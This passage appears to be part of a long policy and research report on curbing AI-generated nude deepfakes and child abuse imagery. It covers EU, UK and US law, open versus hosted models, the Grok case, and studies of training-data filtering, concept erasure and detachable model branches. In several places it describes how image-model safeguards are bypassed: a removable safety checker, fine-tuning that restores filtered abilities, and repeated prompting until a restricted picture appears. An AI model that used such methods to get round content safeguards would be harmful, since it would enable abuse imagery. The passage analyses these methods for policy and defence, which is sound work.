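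Suppose a developer publishes a model that easily turns a holiday photograph into a fake nude, and its only safeguard is a checker that users can disable with a small change to the code. That change hardly seems a significant modification, so the developer would probably be breaking the ban. If a user first has to collect nude images and train the model further, the developer has a better defence. The ban would then favour filtering and erasure over a removable checker, but only if fine-tuning counts as a "significant" modification, and the regulation doesn't define "significant".

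It is also uncertain how the AI Act applies to open models. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which also has components such as a user interface, so a developer might argue that a bare file of weights isn't covered. But the recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that the legislators meant to include at least some of them. Under the recital, corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A developer who can't recall downloaded copies presumably doesn't have to, though it might have to fix the next version or stop distributing the old one.

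The ban applies to users only if they intend to produce the prohibited material. It also has a large gap, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer, its word for someone who uses a system, excludes people acting in a purely personal and non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is therefore a matter for national criminal law, which the Act leaves in place.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law that regulates online platforms, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services.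 A regulator may find it easier to put pressure on an app store than to locate an app's anonymous operator.

Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Few of the large sites, then, had closed voluntarily, though a first-day count is little guide to what enforcement will achieve in a year. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, fifteen months after the deadline. The Commission's guidelines on how to apply the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

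### The British offence and authorised testing

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. British law already prohibited the images, but not the models that offenders had fine-tuned to produce them.

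The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Downloading a general image model is not an offence under it, but training that model further on abuse images is, even before anyone generates a picture. Police can therefore act on the model itself, and sellers are liable as well as users. The factsheet mentions a web page that linked to models imitating 128 named victims of abuse.

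This offence is the strongest example of law doing something that technical restrictions can't. Filtering and erasure can at most make further training more laborious, but the offence lets police arrest people for that training and for trading the resulting models. It doesn't help police find a model on an encrypted disk, though, and it doesn't cover the general models that offenders start from.

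A host that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it, or blocks access, once it does. This spares hosts from inspecting every upload but gives them little reason to look. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, applies to people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse.

These offences did not take effect immediately, and the official version of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed them as prospective in late August. In July, *Crime and Policing Act*, a briefing for police by the law firm DWF, explained that parts of the Act had taken effect and others awaited further regulations.

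The Act also addresses a legal obstacle to testing. Hanson (2025), then the responsible minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies faced serious legal risk if they checked whether their models could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. His amendment allowed ministers to create a defence for people they authorise to run such tests. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Stability AI tests for adult nudity as a proxy for CSAM, and an authorised tester could check how reliable that proxy is.

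The power depends on regulations that ministers have to write, and it permits testing without requiring it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Testers would also have to follow safety conditions, and the UK government kept open the option of making serious breaches a criminal offence punishable by a fine. These precautions are reasonable for such material, but they will probably limit testing to a few organisations.

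### Whom the rules bind

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act doesn't regulate image models or prohibit making a picture that nobody else sees.

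| Rule | Developer | Host or platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Liable if the system is meant for banned material or lacks adequate safeguards | Same duty if it provides the system itself | Liable for deliberate use, except purely personal use |
| UK offence | Liable only for tools made or adapted for CSAM | Liable if it learns of such a tool and doesn't promptly remove it | Liable for making, adapting or possessing such a tool |
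| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No duty | Must remove reported images within 48 hours | Liable for publishing |

The American approach applies whichever model produced the image and whether or not anyone removed a filter. But the victim first has to find the picture, and 48 hours is long enough for other people to copy it. The Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as arguing that removal after the harm is far from sufficient. She was defending the EU's choice to ban the tool, but the two approaches can be combined, since someone can always make a picture with a tool that the ban didn't stop.

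### Offering a model only as a service

People who favour closed access think even good laws come too late, because no fine undoes the harm to a child whose face appears in abuse images. They argue that most people with lawful purposes can get the pictures they want from a hosted service, so a developer that can't reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model should not release the weights.

Closed access also avoids some of the damage that other restrictions cause. A company that runs its own model doesn't have to choose, as Mostaque did, between children and sexual content in its training data. It can train on both and refuse requests that combine them. It can also correct a bad rule within hours.

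The argument is stronger for a new ability than for one that is already widespread. Someone turned away by a host can use an older open model, and those models are good enough to make a convincing fake nude. Keeping the next model closed denies that person only its improvements, such as better likenesses or video. It also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model, as Alibaba did with Qwen Image 2.1 in September 2026.

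None of the three laws requires closed access. The EU ban comes closest, because a developer who can't make an open release adequately safe may have to offer the model in Europe only as a service, or not at all.

### The Grok case

The theory assumes that a host will use its control. In December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X made thousands of sexualised images with Grok, which his AI company xAI fully controlled. They could request the images in a public post, without a graphics card, fine-tuning or any knowledge of how to disable a filter.

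In the second week of January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, and payment makes users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make them. Several days later, X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The announcement came roughly two to three weeks after the images began to spread widely.

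No developer of an open model could ever have changed every user's copy, so in that respect the case supports closed access. But xAI controlled its service from the beginning and could have tested the feature before launch. OpenAI took only days to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, so two or three weeks is a long time for a hosted service. The delay seems to have been due more to priorities than to technology.

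It is hard to compare the harm from Grok and open models because Grok's images appeared in public, where journalists and researchers could count them, while nobody can count the images people make on their own computers. The Grok case does show that a popular hosted service with weak restrictions can reach far more people than a model that requires some technical skill, so closed weights alone are a poor indicator of safety.

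It also shows how law and hosting depend on each other. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on such systems, and that member states and the European Parliament added one in their negotiating positions the following March. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* linked the agreement to the worldwide outrage over Grok. The ban applied about eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for European legislation but much slower than even a reluctant host. It will be most useful in the next case, because a provider now has a legal duty to prevent such images and correct misuse without waiting for a scandal.

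Even so, the ban would not cover some of the pictures that led to it. UA.News mentions a fake image of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it doesn't appear to cover an ordinary bikini picture. The legislators had reasons for the narrow definition, which also protects clothes-fitting apps and much art and satire. A host can set a broader rule, as X eventually did.

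### What advocates of open models reply

Companies that publish weights argue that closed access would give a few firms too much control over what people can create. Stability AI calls its models building blocks for developers worldwide, and told Congress that open release lets others adapt a model and build their own applications. A small company that depends on a hosted service has to accept its prices, its filters and its decision to withdraw a model. A host may also forbid an artist from depicting a subject that is legal where she lives. Stability AI has a commercial interest in this argument, but competition among hosts doesn't fully solve the problem, since they can adopt similar rules under pressure from the same payment companies or governments.

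The research argument is better supported. Rando and colleagues needed the 2022 checker's files to recover its hidden list, and the researchers who developed concept erasure needed weights they could change. Much of what is known about restrictions on image models comes from open ones. Outsiders could test Grok with prompts, but they couldn't examine how xAI's block worked or check whether the underlying model had changed.

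A host could give selected researchers access to the weights, as Stability AI did for twelve days in 2022. This would partly answer the objection, but the company would choose its own critics and could end their access if it disliked their findings. Independent selection would help, and the British plan for authorised testers could become an example if ministers rather than the companies choose the testers.

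In a 2024 report on open-weight AI models in general, NTIA advised the US government to monitor their risks but not to restrict them for now. That is a sensible default for most image models, because lawful users would lose a lot under restrictions and older versions would stay in circulation anyway. It is harder to defend for a model that can easily produce CSAM, because the developer can't correct a failure once the weights are released, and the benefits of openness don't depend on the model being able to produce such material.

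## Whether filtering removes the ability, and what it costs

People who argue for data filtering assume that a model can't draw something that wasn't in its training images. Users who complained about Stable Diffusion 2.0 assumed that filtering also makes a model worse at other things. Comparing Stability AI's published models can't test either assumption, because no two of them differ only in their training images.

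In 2022, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it. The company didn't report rates, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a much larger version of this experiment and published the numbers.

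### Seven training sets

The researchers collected 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a classifier that sorts unsafe images into nine categories, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent. The researchers then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven versions of the collection, including one without any flagged images and others that repeated flagged images or had fewer harmless ones.

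Each model generated one picture for each of the same 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they asked for or hinted at unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training images | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe share | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
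| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output, but the increase levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe training images from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than one percentage point to the share of unsafe output. Three other classifiers, including the 2022 checker and ShieldGemma 2, gave rates of unsafe output from 9.2 to 19.3 percent for the model trained on no flagged images, but all three ranked the models trained with 0, 1.2 and 5 percent flagged images in the same order.

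On harmless prompts, all seven models produced about 1 percent unsafe pictures, so filtering made no visible difference. This counts against the argument that filtering helps website visitors who make innocent requests. Stable Diffusion, however, did sometimes return nudity for innocent prompts. Captions may explain the difference, because a sexual picture on the web can have an innocent caption, while the captions in this experiment mostly described what the picture showed.

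### Share or number

A filter that misses one unsafe image in a hundred leaves far more of them in a collection of billions than in one of millions. Developers therefore need to know whether the number of unsafe images matters or only their share of the collection.

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the rate of unsafe output depends on the share of unsafe images in the training data rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe output in a collection of 8 million images and 26.2 percent in a collection of 1 million. When the share stayed at 1.2 percent and the collection shrank from 8 million to 1 million, the rate hardly changed (20.6 and 21.5 percent), and the difference could be chance. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because training on so few images makes a worse model in general.

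Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million views, so images in smaller datasets were repeated more often. Each image was used about three times when the dataset had 8 million images and about 26 times when it had 1 million. The 96,000 unsafe images therefore accounted for about 310,000 views in the first case and 2.5 million in the second. Either the number of unsafe views or the share of unsafe images in the dataset could explain the difference between the models.

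To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of the number of times the model sees them, the researchers trained another model with 0.6 percent unsafe images for twice as long. Doubling the views hardly changed the rate, which went from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. A model trained for the normal time with twice the share, 1.2 percent, had a rate of 20.0 percent. This suggests that the share matters more than the number of views, but the comparison rests on a single long run, and each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

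On this evidence, developers should judge a filter by the fraction of unsafe images it leaves behind. But the largest collection in the experiment had under 9 million images, so the rule may not hold for one several hundred times larger, such as the list of 5.8 billion images that Stable Diffusion 2.0's training images came from.

The researchers also fitted a curve to their results. With *p* as the unsafe share of the training set in percent, it is:

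unsafe rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

At *p* = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so the curve gives 16.6 + 5.3 = 21.9 percent. At *p* = 5 it gives 25.5 percent. If the curve is right, the first unsafe images have the most effect, so the few that a filter misses have more effect than the many it catches. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has four adjustable numbers and the seven models had only four different unsafe shares, so some version of the curve was almost bound to fit.

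### The size of the effect

Friedrich and colleagues call the result at 1.2 percent a 17-fold amplification, because 20.6 divided by 1.2 is about 17. This is misleading because the model trained on no flagged images still scored 16.6 percent, which the same division would count as infinite amplification. The unsafe training images account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points.

The two percentages also measure different things: one is the share of unsafe pictures in a general collection, and the other comes from a test in which nine out of ten prompts were meant to elicit unsafe content. On the harmless prompts, the model whose training images were 1.2 percent unsafe produced 0.9 percent unsafe pictures, so it did not amplify the unsafe share.

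The paper's main figure for the benefit of filtering has a similar problem. The paper reports that filtering lowers the unsafe rate on adversarial prompts by about 10 points, from 28.2 to 18.3 percent. But the 28.2 percent is the rate for the set with 5 percent unsafe images, which the researchers made by repeating images. Filtering the original collection would lower the rate from 22.8 to 18.3 percent, a drop of 4.5 points, which removes about a fifth of the unsafe output rather than a third.

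The reduction of a fifth held up when the researchers retrained the models at 0 and 1.2 percent with different random starting points and generated the pictures with different random noise. The averages were 17.7 and 21.8 percent, again about 4 points apart. Single results varied a lot, and the model trained without flagged images scored from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. The exact spread is uncertain because the first row of the published tables of these results is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error. Differences of two or three points between single models in this study may therefore be due to chance.

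### What remains at zero

The remaining 16.6 percent matters more to the dispute, because it should be close to the 1 percent on harmless prompts if filtering removed the ability.

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images. To check, the researchers kept only images that all four classifiers accepted, discarding another 14.7 percent of the collection. The model trained on the rest still scored 13.6 percent, and even this small improvement is uncertain because results varied between runs. In the ordinary filtered set, at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0 percent of the images.

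The problem persists when a model is trained on real images instead of synthetic ones. A model trained on 1.49 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1 percent compared with 16.6 percent. The synthetic images could still contribute to the problem, since they reflect the tendencies of the generators that made them. The photographs were fewer and had different captions, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of real images alone.

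In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder. It is pretrained on web text, so it can represent unsafe ideas even if the denoising network was never trained on them. They tested this by replacing the encoder and retraining.

| Text encoder | Unsafe rate, filtered data | Unsafe rate, original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6 | 20.6 |
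| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP retrained to remove unsafe associations. Replacing ordinary CLIP with it lowered the rate by at least 5 points, more than filtering did with any of the three encoders. Image quality was about the same for the two.

In the current version of the paper, the researchers put less blame on the encoder. They averaged the default encoder's embeddings for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as the "unsafe" direction, and removed it from the embeddings during generation. The unsafe rate did not fall (15.6 percent before, 16.8 percent after). They now think that much of the remaining unsafe output comes from the denoising network, which can assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts.

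They reached this conclusion by elimination, and the test rules out only an encoder that stores "unsafe" along one simple direction. SafeCLIP's result still shows the encoder matters a good deal.

### Unsafe pictures from safe parts

Kale and colleagues had already shown the mechanism with blond hair and glasses. It could also produce violent images. A kitchen knife, a frightened man and a dark street are each harmless, and any useful model has to be able to generate all of them, but a picture that combines them can still be a threat. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove images of knives or people from the training data.

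Nudity should be different, because it depends on visual details that most harmless pictures don't show. The results by category fit this prediction. The table gives the percentage of all 10,000 pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each category.

| Category | Share of flagged training images | Output, original data | Output, filtered data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9 | 4.54 | 2.71 | −40% |
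| Sexual content | 13.7 | 3.20 | 2.39 | −25% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5 | 3.72 | 2.92 | −22% |
| Violence | 14.3 | 5.47 | 4.98 | −9% |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.57 | +27% |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | +28% |

The last two rows are based on a few dozen pictures each and probably show no change. The contrast between nudity and violence is larger, and it makes sense because filtering works better on things with a distinctive look than on arrangements of ordinary things.

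Even so, a lot of nudity remained. In a sample of 4,000 prompts, about 400 asked for nudity, and 154 of those produced an unsafe picture, although the model had trained on no flagged images. It may have learned enough from swimwear, paintings and partly covered bodies to generate nudity, or LlavaGuard may flag pictures that most people wouldn't call nude.

The rate for a single picture also understates the chance of getting an unsafe picture by trying the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers ran 256 of the prompts 16 times each on the filtered model. It never produced an unsafe picture for 57 percent of the prompts and always did for 2 percent. For the rest, the outcome depended on the random noise.

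Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives as one reason for filtering out nudity that a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful image. Its figures suggest that filtering alone wasn't enough, and that the filtered models still had a good deal of the ability. Later suppression training reduced successful attempts to generate abuse images and non-consensual intimate images by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models.

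To keep a model from generating abuse images of children, a developer can at least filter nudity out of the training data, even if pictures of children remain. Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully test whether this works. Some nudity survived their filter, which is discouraging because it suggests that removing the flagged pictures does not fully remove the concept of nudity from the model.

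### What the classifier counts

The rates depend on LlavaGuard, which the researchers used both to filter the training images and to classify the output. Its categories include weapons, drug use and disasters, so it could classify a war film's poster as unsafe. The researchers say that their definition of "unsafe" is a working one and that the results are not evidence about illegal content.

Some of the remaining 16.6 percent may also be false positives. One version of the model trained without flagged images scored 33.5 percent a quarter of the way through training and 15.6 percent at the end. It never had unsafe images to learn from, so it is unlikely to have been twice as able to draw them at the earlier point. More likely, the classifier mistook blurred or misshapen bodies for unsafe content. The researchers saw this in another test, where a damaged model's distorted pictures set off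 the classifier. Poor drawing can't explain all the unsafe verdicts, since harmless prompts led to few of them, but people would have to look at a sample of the pictures to say how much it contributes.

Felix Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs. The company provided computing power, and its FLUX models generated a large part of the training images. It filters its own data, so it has an interest in a finding that filtering works and has no drawbacks. The finding that much of the ability remains after filtering is less convenient for the company. Other researchers can request the models, images and labels to check the results.

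### After training on attractive pictures

Developers usually finish a model by training it further on a small set of especially good-looking images. The researchers did this with about 3,100 images that none of the four classifiers had flagged. The unsafe rate rose for all seven models. For the model whose earlier training data contained no flagged images, it rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, almost as high as the rate for the models with the most unsafe data before this step.

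The paper points out that the models stayed in the same order and that the gap between the cleanest and the dirtiest only shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points. For a developer with an ordinary collection, filtering lost a larger share of its advantage. The model at 1.2 percent went from 20.6 to 26.6, so the advantage of filtering fell from about 4 points to 1.3, which is within the variation between runs.

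The increase probably happened because the model became better at drawing in general. It could render the unsafe subjects it already knew more realistically, though it learned nothing new about them from these pictures. A repeat with a twentieth of the steps gave the same increase of 8.7 points, so the unusually long training, about 1,600 passes through the small collection, was not the cause.

A developer who measures the benefit of filtering before this last stage will therefore overestimate it.

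### Seventeen open models

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts on 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rates for hate and self-harm rose fastest, while the rate for nudity stayed roughly flat.

They offer several explanations. Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so unsafe requests succeed more often. Size alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because in their experiment a model three times larger was no more unsafe than the small one. Many developers filter out nudity but leave the other categories mostly alone, which would explain the flat line. Safety training after the main training could also explain it.

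A third possibility is that developers try to block a narrower range of content. Black Forest Labs had outside testers try nearly 4,000 prompts and reported that its FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. The testers counted only non-consensual intimate images and child abuse images as failures. A model could do well on that test and badly on LlavaGuard's nine categories. This explanation is convenient for Friedrich's employer, but the logic is sound.

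The trend can't show which explanation is right, because the models differ in data, design and safety training, and most developers don't disclose enough to separate the effects of each.

### What the averages miss

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably worsen the model's images. The FID on everyday scenes, where lower is better, was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one. Their scores for how well pictures matched prompts were 0.261 and 0.260, respectively. The filtered model came last of the seven on a score that predicts human preferences, but the difference was negligible.

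As in the erasure tests, these scores would probably miss a narrow problem like the tangled limbs in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They also cover only the seven main training sets and the encoder swap. The stricter filter, which discarded another 14.7 percent of the images, is more likely to have done damage, but it has no published quality scores.

Such averages also don't show the loss of pictures of women that led OpenAI to reweight the training data for DALL-E 2. Its filters had removed about 5 percent of the data, mostly images that broke no rule. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in the captions, while "man" became 6 percent less frequent. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

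The reweighting is simple in principle. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. The remaining collection is two-thirds cats. If each remaining dog counts double in training, the balance is back to where it was. For real images nobody has to list the affected groups. A small classifier estimates the probability that a given picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, and the weight is:

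weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 percent of the original. Reweighting can restore a group's share, but not the variety lost when pictures were removed. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company later made its filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

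### A branch that can be detached

Removing an image from the training data also removes anything else a model could have learned from it. A photograph of a rifle on a beach, for example, also shows how shadows fall on sand. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what such images teach about rifles while keeping what they teach about shadows. Their measurements are the clearest evidence so far that filtering can cause a model to lose useful knowledge.

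Their design changes the attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Each layer gets three separate sets of weights, or branches, called safe, unsafe and shared. During training, a language model splits every caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle", which goes to the unsafe branch, and "A dark object resting on sand", which goes to the shared branch. For a permitted subject, the first half goes to the safe branch instead. The layer adds the results together:

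change to the picture = shared branch + safe branch (for a permitted image)

change to the picture = shared branch + unsafe branch (for a restricted image)

After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch. The shared branch should retain what it learned about dark objects and sand, but it was never given the word "rifle" during training.

In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers declared 0 to 4 safe and 5 to 9 unsafe, and included thick strokes only in the unsafe training digits. After they removed the unsafe branch, the model drew thick versions of 0 to 4, which were not in its training data, and did not draw 5 to 9.

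The main test used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers treated 131 classes as safe, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives. The other 869, such as garbage trucks and daisies, stood in for unsafe content. The researchers compared a model trained only on the safe classes, a model trained on everything, and a model with the detachable branch removed. A classifier checked whether the generated images showed the requested class. The table gives the results for the newer of two model designs.

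| Model | FID, safe classes | Match with the prompt | Correct safe class | Restricted class drawn when requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe classes only | 8.23 | 0.63 | 79% | 0% |
| All classes | 6.68 | 0.79 | 83% | 56% |
| Branch removed | 7.32 | 0.75 | 91% | 0% |

The model trained only on the safe classes was worse at drawing those same classes. It followed prompts less well and its pictures were less varied, though it scored better on one measure of realism. Making it as large as the model with three branches didn't help, so the images missing from its training are probably the reason.

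Removing the branch recovered more than half of the loss in FID and three-quarters of the loss in prompt matching. The restriction also worked fairly well when prompts described a restricted object without naming it. The model drew the object 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for the model trained on everything.

Rajan and colleagues also asked the models for pictures of dogs made of bronze, moss and other materials that were common in the restricted photographs but rare in the dog photographs. They scored the pictures by similarity to a reference image. The safe-only model scored 0.689, the full model 0.771 and the model without its unsafe branch 0.740.

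These tests have the advantage that nobody disputes what a garbage truck is. They can't say how the method handles pornography or gore.

### Why both findings can be right

One team measured no loss in performance and the other measured a clear loss, but they removed very different amounts of data. Rajan and colleagues also trained on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images, 38 percent of which fell under their restrictions, and repeated the ImageNet test with 150 randomly chosen safe classes. The table orders the results by how much the filter removed. Lower scores are better for FID, and higher scores are better for DPG-Bench, which tests how well a model follows detailed prompts. Scores are comparable only within a row.

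| Training data | Removed | Score without filtering | Score with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images (Friedrich and colleagues) | 1.2% of images | FID 27.9 | FID 28.1 |
| CC12M (Rajan and colleagues) | 38% of images | DPG-Bench 84.2 | DPG-Bench 79.3 |
| ImageNet, random classes kept | 85% of classes | FID 8.67 | FID 19.09 |
| ImageNet, dogs kept | 87% of classes | FID 6.68 | FID 8.23 |

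A model trained without one image in a hundred still has nearly everything it needs to learn about light, shapes and materials, unlike a model trained without images of most of the world. Filtering a web collection for pornography and gore is probably much closer to the first row than to the others.

The damage from filtering depends on more than the share removed. The two ImageNet tests removed about the same share, but the random selection did far more damage. Dogs resemble one another, so the remaining pictures of one breed help the model draw another, whereas pictures of acoustic guitars do little to help it draw tree frogs. The damage presumably also depends on how much the removed pictures would have helped the model draw the remaining subjects.

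There is an old argument about whether removing nudes from the training data makes a model worse at anatomy. Nudes are a small share of any general collection, which suggests that removing them would do little harm, but they are closely related to images of clothed people, so any harm would probably show up in bodies and poses. Neither team tested this. Someone could do so by prompting the models that Friedrich and colleagues have released, including those trained with extra unsafe images, for people in difficult poses and counting the limbs in the results.

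The amount removed also helps explain why the two teams disagree about whether filtering removes the ability. A model trained only on images of dogs can't draw a garbage truck, because its training images contain none of the truck's visual features. The safe-only model trained on the more varied images of CC12M still drew a restricted subject in 5.9 percent of requests for one. In the experiment on unsafe images, nearly all the relevant features remained after filtering. Filtering can make a model unable to draw something, but it works best when the subject looks distinctive and little else in the collection resembles it.

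### What would have to stay out of an open release

A developer who publishes a filtered model doesn't need to withhold anything else, because the model was never trained on the unwanted images. However, the filter must also remove images of the separate elements that a model could combine into unwanted ones, and for violence these include things that any general model needs to be able to depict.

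A developer who uses a detachable branch must leave the unsafe branch out of the published file and keep every complete copy of the model private. Anyone who has the branch can generate the restricted subjects again, as Rajan and colleagues confirmed by switching it on. A company could still publish the rest of the model and use the branch on its own servers, for instance for customers whose purposes it has checked.

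Deleting the unsafe branch removes most of the model's ability to draw restricted subjects, but not all of it. On CC12M, the model without that branch still drew the restricted subject in 13.3 percent of requests, compared with 56.4 percent for the full model and 5.9 percent for a model that never saw such images. It recovered about three-fifths of the DPG-Bench score lost to filtering, but only about a third of the loss on a second quality test. The restricted subjects included Batman and the Mona Lisa, for which many companies would accept that trade, but for the worst content it is safer to leave the images out of training altogether.

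A developer would also have to decide what the shared branch may learn. The researchers compared two ways of splitting captions such as "a bronze teapot". When they assigned "bronze" to the shared branch, the model could still apply it to dogs after they removed the unsafe branch, and did so better than when they assigned it to the unsafe branch. The choice is easy for bronze but harder for pornography, because the knowledge worth keeping, about skin, bodies and poses, is very close to the knowledge that has to be removed. None of the 11 restricted categories on CC12M was sexual, so nobody knows whether captions can separate the two.

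Children were one of the 11 categories. In principle, a developer could train a model on ordinary pictures of children, keep what it learns from them about playgrounds and daylight, and delete the branch that draws children. The resulting model would be as useless for family scenes as one filtered in the ordinary way, and since the average across the categories was 13.3 percent, it might still draw a child fairly often. Developers could not train either branch on actual abuse images, because possessing them is illegal.

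## Whether restrictions in the weights survive further training

Data filters and erasures are harder to bypass than a safety checker because removing their effects usually takes further training. How much this helps depends on how much training is needed and on whether fine-tuning for ordinary purposes also removes the restriction. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering lost most of its advantage when they finished training their models on harmless, attractive pictures.

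### Filtering out children

Mostaque said that an open model can't include both children and sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing images of children from the training data, because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, with the glasses replacing sexual content as the separate element that a model could combine with a child.

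The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in captioned images. On 10,000 pictures of people, the best method using only captions found 59 percent of the children, the best using only images found 88 percent, and the best combination found 94 percent. The combination also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without a child. When the researchers applied it to a general collection of 2.3 million images, it removed 27 percent of them, although only about 7 percent of the collection showed a child. Roughly three in four of the removed pictures therefore showed no child. An estimated 9,800 pictures of children stayed in, and a collection of billions filtered the same way would keep millions of them.

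The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of this collection and of a larger one selected for human faces. The models all used the design of the first Stable Diffusion and differed only in their training data. People rated whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made such pictures rarer, and the children in them looked about seven years older on average. But 12 attempts with prompts alone still gave a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Further training on ordinary pictures of children brought the number of attempts needed back to about the unfiltered level and removed more than half of the age difference. Filtering had no detectable effect on whether the researchers could teach a model to depict a particular person, though only five raters judged those pictures.

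The model trained on the face collection needed 9 attempts, compared with 12 for the general model. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering will work even less well for commercial models, because more pictures of children remain in a larger collection after filtering. But they also estimate that children made up about 2 percent of the filtered face collection and 0.6 percent of the filtered general one. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unwanted images matters more than their number, so the face collection's higher share could explain the difference in attempts just as well.

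The filter had side effects that mostly did not show up in a general quality score. The face-trained model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child. Raters judged the women in pictures of a "mother" to be older than before. The face-trained model also drew "mother" and "woman" more often as paintings or other stylised pictures. A filter with fewer false positives fixed two of these problems in the face-trained model, but it made the general model worse at playgrounds.

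### From a success rate to a number of attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose a user wants a picture of a purple bicycle from a model that draws bicycles well but rarely gets the colour right. The table compares two invented success rates, assuming ten seconds per picture.

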